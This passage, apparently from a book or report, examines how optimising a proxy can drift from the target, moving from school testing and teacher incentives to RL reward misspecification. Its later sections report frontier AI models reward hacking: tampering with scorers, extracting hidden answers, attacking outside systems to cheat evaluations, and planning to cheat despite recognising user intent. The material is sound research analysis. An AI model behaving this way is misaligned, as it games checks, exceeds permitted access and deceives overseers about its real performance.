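From 1996, Chicago's public schools could go on probation if their reading scores on a multiple-choice test were low, and pupils with low scores could have to repeat a year. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) combined two signs of cheating to detect tampering by teachers or administrators. One was an unusual jump in a class's scores that disappeared the next year, as it would if the pupils had never learnt the material. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as an identical run from many pupils in the class.

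"Rotten Apples" (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators on standardised tests occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's public elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The estimate is a minimum because the method would miss careful cheating. It doesn't show how the higher stakes affected learning overall, because most teachers may have responded by teaching better or by drilling their pupils.

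*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) tested this more directly in a randomised trial of 100 rural primary schools in Kenya. Half the schools, chosen by lot, entered a two-year programme that awarded teachers prizes worth 21–43% of a month's salary if their school's exam results were high or had improved. Pupils who missed the exam counted as low scorers, so a school couldn't gain by keeping its weakest pupils at home.

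Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. More pupils sat the exam, although the drop-out rate stayed the same. The gains did not last once the programme ended. The prizes evidently raised effort on the proxy, but there is little sign that they had a lasting benefit for the target. There is also no evidence that they made the target worse, so this is a case of a widening gap between proxy and target rather than over-optimisation.

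*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial in India that had a different result. The trial randomly assigned 300 government-run rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh to bonuses for individual teachers, bonuses for the whole school, or no bonus. The bonuses depended on how much pupils' average scores in maths and language improved. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the schools without bonuses.

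The trial had two checks on whether teaching to the test produced those gains. The tests included conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones, and pupils improved on both. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. We would expect scores in these subjects to fall if teachers had simply moved effort from them to maths and language. Perhaps children who read and calculate better also learn other subjects more easily.

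The size of the reward doesn't obviously explain the difference between the trials. The Indian bonuses averaged about 3% of annual pay, or roughly a third of a month's salary, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes. But the Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes, while the Indian schools earned more for any improvement above a threshold. The tests and the schools also differed. With two trials we can't tell which of these differences mattered, but we can tell that paying for a proxy can help the target.

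### Competition can favour habits that nobody chose

Teachers in these trials could respond to the incentive deliberately. Competition can also raise a proxy through selection, without anyone intending it, when the habits of those who score well spread. For example, the laboratories that publish most may train the next generation of scientists and pass on methods that produce many papers.

Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, built a computer simulation that combines such selection with individual motives. In an earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath, selection pushed research methods all the way towards publication output at the expense of rigour. The scientists in that model had no wish to do good science, and Braganza wanted to know whether adding one would make a difference.

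Each simulated person has a practice, represented as a direction between two axes, one for the proxy and one for the goal, which are 45 degrees apart in the main runs. Ten units of effort aimed straight at the proxy produce 10 units of the proxy and about 7 of the goal. Aiming the same effort straight at the goal reverses these amounts, and aiming it halfway between the two produces about 9 of each. Aiming entirely at the proxy is therefore wasteful here but still does some good.

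In every round, people adjust their effort. They lose more by missing a threshold set by everyone else's proxy scores than they gain by beating it by the same amount. They may also value their contribution to the goal for its own sake. They weigh these incentives against the burden of effort, which is lighter for the talented. Some of those below the threshold then drop out, and each newcomer who replaces them copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner with a small random change. The level of competition is the share of people who lose, so at 0.9 only the top tenth succeed.

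More competition at first increased effort and kept talented people in the system, but it also removed people whose practices served the goal. Over 100 rounds with no intrinsic motivation, results on the goal were best at a competition level of about 0.6. Above that level, many people had so little hope of reaching the threshold that they cut their effort. People with goal-oriented practices were especially likely to give up, even if they were talented. So a stronger incentive can reduce the total pressure on a proxy if it makes success seem unattainable.

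Braganza then gave people a moderate intrinsic motivation and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. Practices drifted towards the proxy but stopped before they served only the proxy. People whose practices drifted very far contributed little to the goal and knew it, so they had less reason to work hard and tended to lose. The level of competition affected the speed of the drift but had little effect on where it stopped, which depended on how well the proxy matched the goal and how much people cared about the goal. The level of competition that best served the goal was now only about 0.2.

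These two levels should not guide policy, since they come from invented parameters. In a version with a simpler reward for success and a different selection rule, the best intermediate level disappeared. The limit set by intrinsic motivation remained after that change and several others. When Braganza let people choose their practices as well as their effort, the drift was much faster, but practices settled about twice as far from the pure proxy. If real institutions work similarly, weakening the competition would delay the drift, while lasting improvement would require a better proxy or people with more freedom and desire to pursue the goal.

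### Prizes and rankings for AI developers

AI developers compete on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks used to score and compare systems. A high rank can bring prize money, customers or investment. The target is usually broader than a high score, such as a method that also works on new problems.

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which each entrant divides effort between two kinds of work. Creative effort covers things like designing a new algorithm or using knowledge of the problem, and it is more productive for more able entrants. Mechanistic effort covers routine work, such as trying large numbers of settings or installing standard software packages, and it is equally productive for everyone. Both raise the expected score:

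expected score = return on creative effort, given ability + return on mechanistic effort, given the available AI tools

Creative and mechanistic effort each have diminishing returns, and the burden on the contestant depends on their total. The organiser wants creative effort but can reward only the ranking. Qiu and colleagues compare the contest with a baseline in which the same person works alone for no prize and gains only from the score itself. They call it manipulation when the contest leads someone to do more mechanistic work but no more creative work. In machine learning contests, this amounts to benchmark hacking, which means tuning an entry to the contest's test without solving the underlying problem.

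They find that the least able entrants manipulate and the most able do not. More surprisingly, larger gaps between successive prizes reduce the share of entrants who manipulate. For example, fewer entrants manipulate when the prizes are 6, 4, 3 and 0 than when they are 6, 5, 4 and 3.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a weak entrant gains 10 points from the first hour of tuning, 9 from the second, 8 from the third, and so on, but about 4.5 from each hour of original work. Working alone, the entrant spends three hours, all on tuning. A small prize makes it worth spending five hours, again all on tuning, which counts as manipulation. A large prize makes it worth spending ten. The entrant then spends six hours on tuning and four on original work, because a seventh hour of tuning would add only 4 points.

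This seems to contradict the multitask model, in which a large bonus eliminated work on reasoning. But work on reasoning added nothing to the exam score, whereas creative work does add to the contest score, and pressure can make it worth doing once the easy gains run out. The prediction therefore depends on how well the benchmark registers creative work. It also concerns how many entrants manipulate, rather than how much each one does. The entrant in the example tuned for six hours under the large prize and five under the small one, so the gap between score and real merit could grow even as original work increases.

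Qiu and colleagues checked parts of the model against 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. They used a language model to classify the techniques in about 1,350 publicly shared entries. The average entry contained about 13 mechanistic techniques and one creative one. Experts used more creative techniques than other entrants (1.87 compared with 0.85). After adjusting for differences between contests, this gap was about 0.4, and the two groups showed no clear difference in mechanistic techniques.

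This supports the assumption that ability goes with creative work. However, it compares experts with non-experts, not different prize structures, so it does not test the prediction about prizes. The classification is also rough. When a stronger language model reviewed the techniques the first had labelled creative, it gave the same label to only 63%.

Rankings can also narrow the range of skills that developers work on. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, consider a developer who knows which kinds of task a benchmark covers. Even if the exact questions stay secret, the developer gains nothing in the ranking from improving anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society when it leaves out some tasks that matter. (Developers may also test many private variants of a model and publish only the best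 score.)

The proposed remedy is to choose the test tasks at random and keep them private until the developer has submitted a model. A developer who believes that any useful skill might be tested has reason to improve all of them. The evaluator doesn't need to know about every skill, as long as the developer thinks the evaluator might. But a developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator doesn't know about a skill can still neglect it.

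A score from a single random task is very noisy, so an evaluator would want to use more tasks, and each of them reveals something about future tests. In the main case that Truong and colleagues analyse, the loss to society has an upper limit of

4*B* × *m* ÷ (*m* + number of possible tasks)

where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *B* is the largest possible difference in performance on any one task. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten revealed each week, the limit is 0.36*B* after ten weeks. After 34 weeks it exceeds *B*, which is the most society could lose anyway, so the guarantee has become empty. The actual loss may be much smaller. To restore the incentive in the long run, the evaluator must keep discovering and adding kinds of task that the benchmark has missed, since fresh questions of the same kinds would not help.

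### What plays the part of an incentive in training?

A training algorithm has no motives, and a higher reward doesn't make it try harder. The closest counterpart to the strength of an incentive is the size of reward differences relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the usual objective for reinforcement learning, this penalty plays the same role as the worker's cost of effort in the multitask model.

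Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers before training, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With a penalty strength λ of 1, the ideally trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If the developers double the reward difference or halve λ, this rises to 88%. A worker likewise shifts further towards the rewarded task when the bonus is larger or the effort is less burdensome. When the reward combines several measures, such as correctness and brevity, their relative weights determine which behaviour training favours, as the weights on test and homework did for the student.

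A bonus leads a person to choose longer hours, but doubling the reward doesn't lengthen a training run, because developers decide how many steps to take. If training includes a penalty, doubling the reward changes the solution that training moves towards. Without a penalty, the scale of the reward may not matter much, because many training methods rescale rewards before using them. In best-of-*n* selection it never matters, since doubling every score leaves the same candidate on top.

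People's incentives affect how much effort goes into optimising an AI system's proxy, even when an algorithm does the optimising. A company that expects a higher benchmark rank to bring in customers has a reason to pay for more training steps, more candidates per answer and more attempts at the whole process.

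## How does a more capable optimiser raise it?

A more capable optimiser gets more of the proxy out of each unit of effort. It can also use strategies that a weaker optimiser could not find or carry out. In Hanoi, farming rats took some knowledge of how to keep them alive and breeding, and residents who lacked it could only hunt. Greater efficiency usually produces more of the same behaviour, but a new strategy can replace that behaviour with one that does nothing for the target.

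The switch can be sudden even if skill grows gradually. Suppose residents use whichever method brings in more tails, and skill improves farming faster than hunting. If hunting brings in more at first, residents will switch when farming overtakes it.

| Skill level | Tails a day from hunting | Tails a day from farming | Tails delivered | City rats killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
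| 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 28 | 28 | 0 |

Up to level 3, more skill helps the city. At level 4, farming overtakes hunting, and the number of city rats killed drops from 14 to zero while the tail count rises by four. An official who saw only the tails would have little reason to suspect a problem. The drop is so large because two methods with almost the same proxy score can contribute very different amounts to the target. It would be more gradual if residents divided their time between the methods, or if officials averaged over residents with different levels of skill.

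A strategy with many steps can also become practical suddenly. If an exploit takes ten independent steps and an AI system completes each one 80% of the time, the whole sequence works about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it works about 60% of the time.

### Larger agents in simulated environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on a proxy reward, then scored the agents' behaviour with a separate "true reward", which serves as the target.

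The experiments used four simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, on a motorway with either a slip road or a bottleneck. In the COVID simulation, the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the social distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulation, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

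Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments. Some weight the relevant considerations incorrectly, some use a different measure of the same idea or leave something out, and one measures only part of the road network.

| Environment | Target | Flaw in the proxy | Did the target fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
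| Traffic | Same | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Health cost underweighted | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Smoothness underweighted | No | No |
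| Riverraid | Points | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The last two columns mainly show what happened as the agents' neural networks grew. The number of parameters varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. The target fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly and the agents' behaviour changed, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

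The clearest transition occurred on the motorway with a slip road, where the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let the self-driving car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. Cars already on the motorway far outnumbered those on the slip road, so average speed rose. But the stopped car made no progress, and the average commute became longer.

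In the COVID simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but strict rules are politically damaging when few infections are visible, and the proxy left that out. In the glucose simulation, larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive overall. That is a failure for a patient who has to worry about the bill, the kind of patient Pan and colleagues set the target for, but a richer patient might prefer the larger agent's treatment.

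Greater capability helped the target in one version of Riverraid. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the target was the game's own score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints, even though they shot less. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

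### Which of these changes measure capability?

Pan and colleagues also varied the precision of the agent's actions, the quality of its observations and the number of training steps. They group these with network size under "optimisation power", meaning the range of behaviours the agent can effectively search, not the improbability of the result. Network size, precision and observation quality are aspects of capability, while adding training steps gives the same agent more time to train.

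Network size is not a pure measure of capability either. A larger network does more arithmetic in every training step, so if we measure effort by compute, training it for the same number of steps also takes more effort. More precise actions and better observations avoid most of this problem, but Pan and colleagues report each of them for only one environment. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same and the target fell. When they tested more of the simulated population for COVID, the proxy again changed little and the target fell slightly. These results suggest that capability can change which of several equally high-scoring behaviours an agent settles on. They are not cases of over-optimisation, which requires the proxy to rise.

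Capability and time are not interchangeable. With smoothness underweighted in Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the target, but longer training eventually did.

The proxy and the target still had a strong positive correlation after training in every one of these environments except the motorway where speed replaced commute time. A designer who checked the correlation first would therefore have approved most of the proxies that later failed. Pan and colleagues also tested whether automatic detectors could spot harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector did badly on at least one task, and one scored 45%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

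The experiment shows that greater capability can lower the target, sometimes abruptly, when the proxy stays the same. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the nine proxies to be flawed and the networks were tiny by modern standards. In reward-model experiments with language models, Gao and colleagues did not find that larger models over-optimised more.

### What METR found in frontier models

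Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, can read instructions, write programs and sometimes inspect the code that scores them. METR, an independent organisation that tests such models, has reported many cases of reward hacking. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 tampered with scoring programs or retrieved stored answers instead of doing the programming task.

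METR found this in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 did it in every run. The model was the same, so its capability cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. Those tasks may also have been harder, and the software that connected the model to them was different. METR warned that it may have missed many cases, since its two search methods flagged partly different runs.

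A year later, reward hacking made one of METR's main measurements almost unusable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

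| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

Counting cheating as success gives a figure at least 24 times as high as counting it as failure. The higher figure takes the proxy, a passed test, at face value. The lower one may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks that it cheated on. Discarding the attempts seems like a fair compromise, but it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length. METR considers none of the three figures robust. From other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading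 models. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

Some recent incidents involved strategies that a much weaker system could not have carried out. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts them with early cases such as a game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. These incidents are good evidence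 that greater capability makes new strategies possible, but they don't show how often models use them.

### Do newer models hack more often?

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. Language models judged the record of each attempt and counted a violation only if they found that the model had used a way around the task, evidence that it had done so knowingly, and a connection with the grade. The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of software engineering tasks. The comparison starts from tasks that an earlier and a later model from the same developer had both passed, and the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

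| Model | Tasks passed | With a violation | Without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) | 96 |

Violations rose steeply and then fell steeply in models from both Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI. The rise came mostly from violations spreading to tasks where earlier models had none. Fable 5 had violations on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 had none, and the reverse was true of only one task. In most of these cases, the model had found the official solution in material that the benchmark's designers had left accessible.

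The fall remains when the two models are compared on the same tasks. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks overall than Fable 5, but 32 of its passes had no violation, compared with 13 of Fable 5's. Ranking the two models by passes alone would therefore put them in the wrong order if honest passes are what matters.

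Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall in violation rates to better alignment, and we can't conclude that Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra had better aims. The study used records from earlier tests and did not standardise the conditions, so some models may have had easier access to the official solutions or the internet. The number of attempts could also affect the rates, because the researchers count a task as a violation if any of a model's passing attempts on it was a violation.

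Between releases, developers change a model's size, its data, the amount of reinforcement learning and the training against bad behaviour, while evaluators change the tasks and tools. When all of these change together, we cannot tell from a trend across releases what capability contributed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore declines to infer a general effect of scale from published reward-hacking rates. It recommends that researchers report what the model could inspect, how many runs they made, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole.

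Comparisons across many models give mixed results on whether more capable models hack more. Every model AISI tested on its cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Rogero summarises three other comparisons. A report by Cursor, a company that makes programming software, found more hacking in more capable models, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by exploiting the tests, also showed more hacking in more capable models, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, another benchmark, showed less hacking in more capable models.

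Comparing closely related models makes the cause somewhat easier to isolate. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, V3 and R1-Zero, the second of which had additional reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of the tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning increased the tendency to exploit. But reinforcement learning also improves reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether R1-Zero exploited more tasks because it was more capable or because it had a stronger habit of pursuing reward.

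### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that reward hacking follows from the structure of evaluation and that developers cannot remove it by fixing exploits one by one. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a bonus for one task draws effort away from another.

The argument makes five assumptions. The quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and security. An evaluation measures only some of these dimensions. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that effort is limited. Finally, combining tools creates new dimensions of quality, because tools that work well alone may work badly together.

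The agent gives each dimension a weight:

evaluated dimension: *s* × weight in the evaluation + (1 − *s*) × true weight

unevaluated dimension: (1 − *s*) × true weight

Here *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developers' real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Unevaluated dimensions lose weight relative to evaluated ones, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

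Suppose an agent writes a program that should be fast and readable, and that both qualities matter equally. The evaluation covers only speed and gives it the true weight of 1. If *s* is one-half, the agent gives speed a weight of 1 and readability a weight of one-half. If each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it, the best way to divide ten hours is five on each, for a total value of 4.47. The agent instead spends eight hours on speed and two on readability, for a total value of 4.24, which is about 5% less.

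Wang and Huang treat a more capable agent as one with more effort to spend. With 20 hours, the agent would spend 16 and 4, and the program would be worth 6. So a more capable agent still does better work in this model. The theorem proves that the agent falls short of the ideal, but it doesn't prove that capability lowers the target.

The second half of the argument concerns tools. With *T* tools, the number of dimensions is at least

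*T* + α × *T*(*T* − 1)/2

where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. Suppose that share is 10% and evaluators can afford two checks per tool. With ten tools there are about 15 dimensions and 20 checks, so the evaluators can cover everything. With 100 tools there are 595 dimensions and 200 checks, which cover about a third. With 1,000 tools, the checks cover 4%. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, and that reward hacking therefore becomes more severe without limit.

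The conclusion about coverage follows from the assumptions, but the conclusion about severity doesn't. If we extend the programming example to a large number of equally valuable dimensions, the share of value that the agent loses depends on *s*:

| Share of dimensions evaluated | Value lost if *s* = 0.5 | Value lost if *s* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 4% | 66% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

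When *s* is one-half, the loss shrinks as coverage falls. The agent still cares about the unevaluated dimensions in the right proportions, so an evaluation with almost no coverage causes almost no distortion. When *s* is 0.99, the agent neglects nearly everything outside the evaluation. Wang and Huang rely on distortion increasing steadily as coverage falls, but the theorem they cite proves only that some distortion exists. The danger from adding tools therefore depends heavily on how much the agent cares about things that nobody checks, which the five assumptions do not specify.

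The theorem also assumes that the evaluation leaves some dimensions out entirely. This is probably true of most real evaluations, but it is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from their having fewer outputs than the work has qualities. Wang and Huang hold that a single overall score cannot solve the problem because it compresses all the dimensions into one number. But the developers' objective in their own model is a weighted sum of every dimension, so a single score that reproduced this sum would cause no distortion.

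Effort on one dimension can also improve another, as when clearer reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and easier to follow. Wang and Huang accept that this overlap reduces the distortion. The Indian school trial may be an example, since pupils also improved in subjects that earned no bonus.

They also conjecture that an agent above some threshold of capability will start to use part of its effort to make its work harder to evaluate. The developers might then get worse results from a more capable agent, much as the city did when farming overtook hunting. Wang and Huang analyse this idea only partially and say they have not proved it. Their claim about tools would be easier to test. Researchers could give one model different numbers of tools and measure how well it does on aspects of the work that the evaluation ignores. Since the model and its training would stay the same, this would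 be a fairer comparison than any trend across releases.

### Can greater capability narrow the gap?

A more capable system may better understand what people want and be able to deliver it without an exploit. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *SpecBench*. They asked programming agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each checked a single feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

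Nearly all the models scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam also did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though it never reached zero. Because the proxy scores were almost equal, this comparison is unusually informative about the target. But the models came from different developers and had different training, so capability was not the only thing that varied.

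The result is compatible with the steep rise in deliberate violations on SWE-bench Pro. A weak model may try to write a working database but produce one that fails when two features interact. *SpecBench* includes that failure in the gap, while Luo and colleagues would not call it a violation without evidence of intent. Stronger models may make fewer such mistakes and still cheat more often.

Task difficulty also matters. In *SpecBench*, the gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A model that can solve a problem directly has less need for an exploit, so a new model may hack less on old tasks because they are easier for it. *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, found less hacking in the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models, but its results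 don't rule out that the hacking has only moved to harder tasks. To compare two models fairly, researchers would need to test them on tasks that are about equally hard for each, as well as on the same tasks.

A model can perform well while rarely hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted exploits, and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined few exploits with many honest wins. But a model's behaviour with one kind of exploit did not predict its behaviour with another, so a low exploit rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

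A better understanding of the target also doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue it. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When METR presented the task as help for medical researchers, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

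A fall in detected hacking can also mean that the hacking has become harder to detect. METR found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could catch such problems. METR also warned that a much cleaner record in a later model might be a reason for more concern. Greater capability makes this harder to judge, since a better programmer can write an exploit that looks like a clever solution. Luo and colleagues' judges count a violation only if the record shows signs of intent, so a model that exploited a test without leaving such signs would lower the measured rate.

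## What does more time to optimise add?

Extra time gives any optimiser more independent attempts, more steps that build on earlier ones, and more chances to learn how the scoring works. Officials in Hanoi took about three months to discover the rat farms. If they had taken longer, residents could have made more trips into the sewers, bred more rats from the ones they already had, and found out what the clerks would accept as a tail.

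### Guessing again or learning the answer key

A candidate who knows nothing about a subject can retake an exam of 100 true-or-false questions as often as they like, but sees only the total score each time. They could guess every answer afresh on each attempt and keep the best result, or they could change one answer at a time. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was, so each attempt after the first reveals one answer.

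| Attempts | Average best score from fresh guesses | Average score from changing one answer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 11 | 58 | 55 |
| 51 | 61 | 75 |
| 101 | 62 | 100 |
| 10,001 | 69 | 100 |

Guessing every answer afresh works better at first, because a few attempts usually include a lucky one. But no attempt builds on earlier ones, so the last 9,900 add only seven points. Changing one answer at a time keeps what each attempt reveals and gives a perfect score after 101 attempts. Learning how the scoring works can therefore matter much more than having extra attempts.

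Neither strategy teaches the candidate anything about the subject, so the average score on a new paper would be 50 again. A candidate who spent the time studying would also build on earlier steps, but would keep most of the gain when the paper changed.

AI developers are in a similar position when a benchmark hides its answers but reports scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports as a slow leak of information. Developers who adjust their systems to the scores may overfit, meaning they fit the peculiarities of one set of questions instead of the wider task. The organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning-puzzle competition, acknowledged this risk. By 2024, they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

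### School tests that stay in use

School districts run a slower version of this experiment when they keep a test for several years and then replace it. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor urban US district that used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and another from 1987. The district published each school's results, and people there considered the stakes high. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

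The table gives the median school's results as grade equivalents, which count a school year as ten months. A score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil seven months into third grade.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In maths, the median score fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, and it had recovered fully three years later. By the district's own figures, pupils were doing as well in 1990 as in 1986, but on the old test they were about four months behind the 1986 pupils. They had not necessarily learnt less maths, because the 1986 score probably included the benefit of preparation for that particular test, which teachers had since stopped giving.

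Part of the drop in 1987 came instead from a change in the national sample that publishers use to convert raw results into grade equivalents. The new test used a more recent sample that had done better, so the same performance earned a lower grade equivalent. When Koretz and colleagues rescored the old test against a sample about as recent as the new test's, the 1990 maths median was 3.7, six months below the median on the new test. Five of the 36 schools were at least a year lower on the old test.

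The reading results fit the pattern less well. Scores dropped by eight months when the test changed, but rose by only one month over the next three years. In 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests after the same adjustment.

Other American testing programmes have gone through similar cycles. Hoff (2000) reports that scores usually rise quickly for about the first two years, then stall and eventually fall, a pattern that Koretz called "pretty much universal". *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)* (Linn, 2001) reviews fifty years of test-based school reform and suggests that anyone who proposes a new testing programme is likely to see gains within two or three years, in time for the next election. But "universal" was probably too strong, because a later study described in *Study Disputes ‘Plateau Effect’ in Test Scores* (Sawchuk, 2009) found the plateau after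 early gains in some states but not across the country.

### How a second test reveals inflated scores

A rising score could mean that pupils are learning more or that they are getting better at one test. A separate test with no consequences for the school can help to show which. If pupils know more maths, they should do better on any fair test of it. If they have mainly learnt the habits of one test, much of the gain will disappear on another that nobody prepared them for, as happened in the Kenyan trial of teacher prizes.

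Pupils may not try hard when nothing depends on the result, which would also lower their scores on the second test. Koretz and colleagues checked for this with a parallel form of the district's current test, which had different questions in the same style. Pupils took it a few weeks after the official test, and their median scores were within one month and two percentile points of their official ones. Lack of effort therefore can't explain the much larger differences on other tests. The result also suggests that teachers had not simply drilled the exact questions on the official paper.

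The researchers then wrote a test that covered the same content with other types of question, including open-ended ones. Because these questions may be harder for everyone, they first calibrated the test in two other districts that did not use the official test for accountability. Pupils scored seven months and 15 percentile points lower than on the official test in maths, and three months and seven percentile points lower in reading. Much of the pupils' earlier gain was apparently specific to the style of the official test.

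*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the evidence for inflated scores is thin and depends partly on an unidentified district and unidentified tests. Outsiders cannot check the district's results, but the researchers had to promise anonymity to get access, and another district withdrew from the study because of the political risk.

Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) warn in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* that comparing pass rates between tests can also mislead. Suppose many pupils are just below the pass mark on a state test, but few are just below it on the national one. A small, real improvement will then raise the state pass rate much more than the national rate, even though nobody's score is inflated.

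These findings changed how specialists think about validating a test. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) holds that evidence from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using a test for accountability.

### Image test sets that lasted

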